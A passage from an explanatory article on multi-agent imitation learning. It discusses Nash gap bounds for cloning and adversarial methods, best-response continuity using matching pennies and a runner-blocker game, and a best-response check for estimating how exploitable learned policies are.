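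Freihaut and colleagues compared cloning, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM in a race to a goal on a 3-by-3 grid, a game with 72 states. Cloning's Nash gap stayed roughly constant however much data it received. Recordings from a mixture of equilibria covered more states and reduced this gap, but did not eliminate it. The gaps of MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM kept falling, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries. In an experiment in the first paper, however, cloning was more efficient than MURMAIL when the recordings had good coverage.

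Querying the expert is realistic if the expert is a program or a person who can use the simulator. MAIL-WARM requires the expert to play many full episodes against an opponent that behaves strangely, which is more demanding than labelling a saved position. Drivers in an old motorway recording can't be asked to do either.

### Dominant strategies and best-response continuity

Some games need neither coverage nor queries. A strategy is dominant if it is a best response to everything that the others might do. In the earlier game where A always earns 1 more than B, for example, always choosing A is dominant. If every expert plays a dominant strategy, *Matching Multiple Experts* proves that

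$$\text{NashGap}(q) \le \frac{2n\,\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. The cloning error $\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}$ is the sum of the absolute differences between an agent's learned and expert action probabilities, averaged over the states in the recordings, for the agent with the largest error.

The proof works because no deviation, even one that leads to an unrecorded state, can earn an agent more than its own expert's policy does, even against imperfect partners. With two agents and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound guarantees a Nash gap of at most 1 if $\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}$ is at most 0.0025. If the expert never randomises, this allows the imitating policy about one wrong action in 800 steps.

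The runner and the blocker have no dominant strategies, since the best route depends on where the blocker goes. For such games the paper offers a weaker condition, best-response continuity. Suppose the other agents' learned policies differ from their experts' by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over the recorded states. Let $\delta(\varepsilon)$ be the most by which any best response to them can then differ from the agent's own expert policy, measured in the same way. The Nash gap is at most

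$$\frac{2n\,\varepsilon_{\text{BC}} + \delta(\varepsilon_{\text{BC}})}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Dominant strategies are the special case $\delta = 0$. In the corridor, both experts keep left. Keeping left remains the best response as long as the other person does so more than half the time, so $\delta$ is also zero for moderate errors.

Matching pennies lacks this continuity. If the matcher's opponent has a learned policy that shows heads 51 per cent of the time instead of 50, the matcher's best response jumps from a fair coin toss to always showing heads. This makes $\delta$ equal to 1 and the bound at least 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$, although no Nash gap can exceed 20. If the winner of each round earns 1 and the loser loses 1, the matcher gains only 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in total. Continuity is therefore sufficient for a small Nash gap but not necessary, and it fails in games like this one, where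 players have to be unpredictable.

An entropy bonus can smooth these jumps. In a game of tag on a 2-by-3 grid, the estimated $\delta$ tended to fall as the weight on entropy rose. But the smoothing applies only when the deviator also values entropy. An opponent who cares only about winning would still show heads every time. Estimating $\delta$ also requires best responses under the true rewards, and anyone who can compute them can measure the Nash gap directly.

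### What this means for adversarial methods

GAIL and its multi-agent versions are trained to match occupancy measures, so even a perfect match gives a guarantee for the value gap but not for the Nash gap. Under the conditions discussed earlier, the experts' policies solve MAGAIL's objective, but so do all other policies that agree with them in the recorded states, and the discriminators cannot distinguish between these solutions.

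The discriminator can push a learner back toward the recorded paths when it strays from them. A blocker trained this way learns to return to familiar positions, but it doesn't learn how an expert would have stopped a runner who came round the far side.

The impossibility results cover every method that starts from recordings, including one that learns a reward first and then retrains the agents on it. Retraining would work with the true rewards, because they also determine what is worth doing in unrecorded states, and the Nash gap would be zero if all agents reached an equilibrium under them. But in the three-state game, the recordings would look the same if the payoffs for matching pennies were slightly different, so a reward learner cannot identify the right payoffs. As in the stag hunt, new policies that reach an equilibrium under the wrong payoffs may then have a large Nash gap under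 the true ones.

Retraining can still help when the user knows something that is not in the recordings. For example, if the runner's reward is its distance from the landmark, a reward function restricted to distances will still apply in places where the runner has never been. MA-AIRL's networks are not restricted in this way, and their ideal output, the logarithm of the expert's action probability, is unknown wherever the expert never acted.

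### The best-response check

Imitation error alone gives little idea of the Nash gap. *Matching Multiple Experts* proves that even calculating the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known. Testing one particular set of policies is much easier. Once the other agents' policies are frozen, finding the best deviation is an ordinary single-agent problem:

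1. Freeze all the learned policies and measure each agent's average true return, $J_i(q)$, when they play together.
2. For one agent at a time, train a replacement $b_i$ on the agent's true reward while the others keep their frozen policies. Start some runs from the agent's own learned policy and others from random policies.
3. Choose the best run on one set of episodes and score it on new ones, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high.
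4. Report the gain $J_i(b_i, q_{-i}) - J_i(q)$ for every agent, with its standard error. The largest gain is the estimate of the Nash gap.

Averaging the gains over the agents would hide a blocker that anyone can beat behind a runner that nobody can.

Apart from sampling error, the estimate is a lower bound on what an agent can gain by deviating. A large gain shows that the policies are exploitable, but a gain near zero may only mean that the optimiser failed to find a weakness. Running the optimiser against a policy with a known flaw, such as a blocker that always guards the left landmark, tests whether it can find one. The deviation test also covers only one deviator at a time, so it can miss weaknesses that two cars could exploit together but not alone.

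If the experts are programs, an evaluator can repeat the check with them in place of the learned policies. Experts are rarely in perfect equilibrium, and if a best response gains 6 against the learned partners and 5 against the experts, most of the gain comes from exploiting the experts' own habits. Nobody knows the true rewards of recorded drivers, so for them the replacement agent can train on what a future user of the simulator would reward, such as a short journey without collisions. The result then applies to that user's objective, not the drivers'.

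Logging the states the deviator visits also helps the user decide how to improve the learned policies. If it stays in states that the expert recordings cover well, the policies are making errors that better imitation could correct. If it moves to states far from any in the recordings, more training on the same data is unlikely to help, and the user needs new recordings of how the experts respond there.
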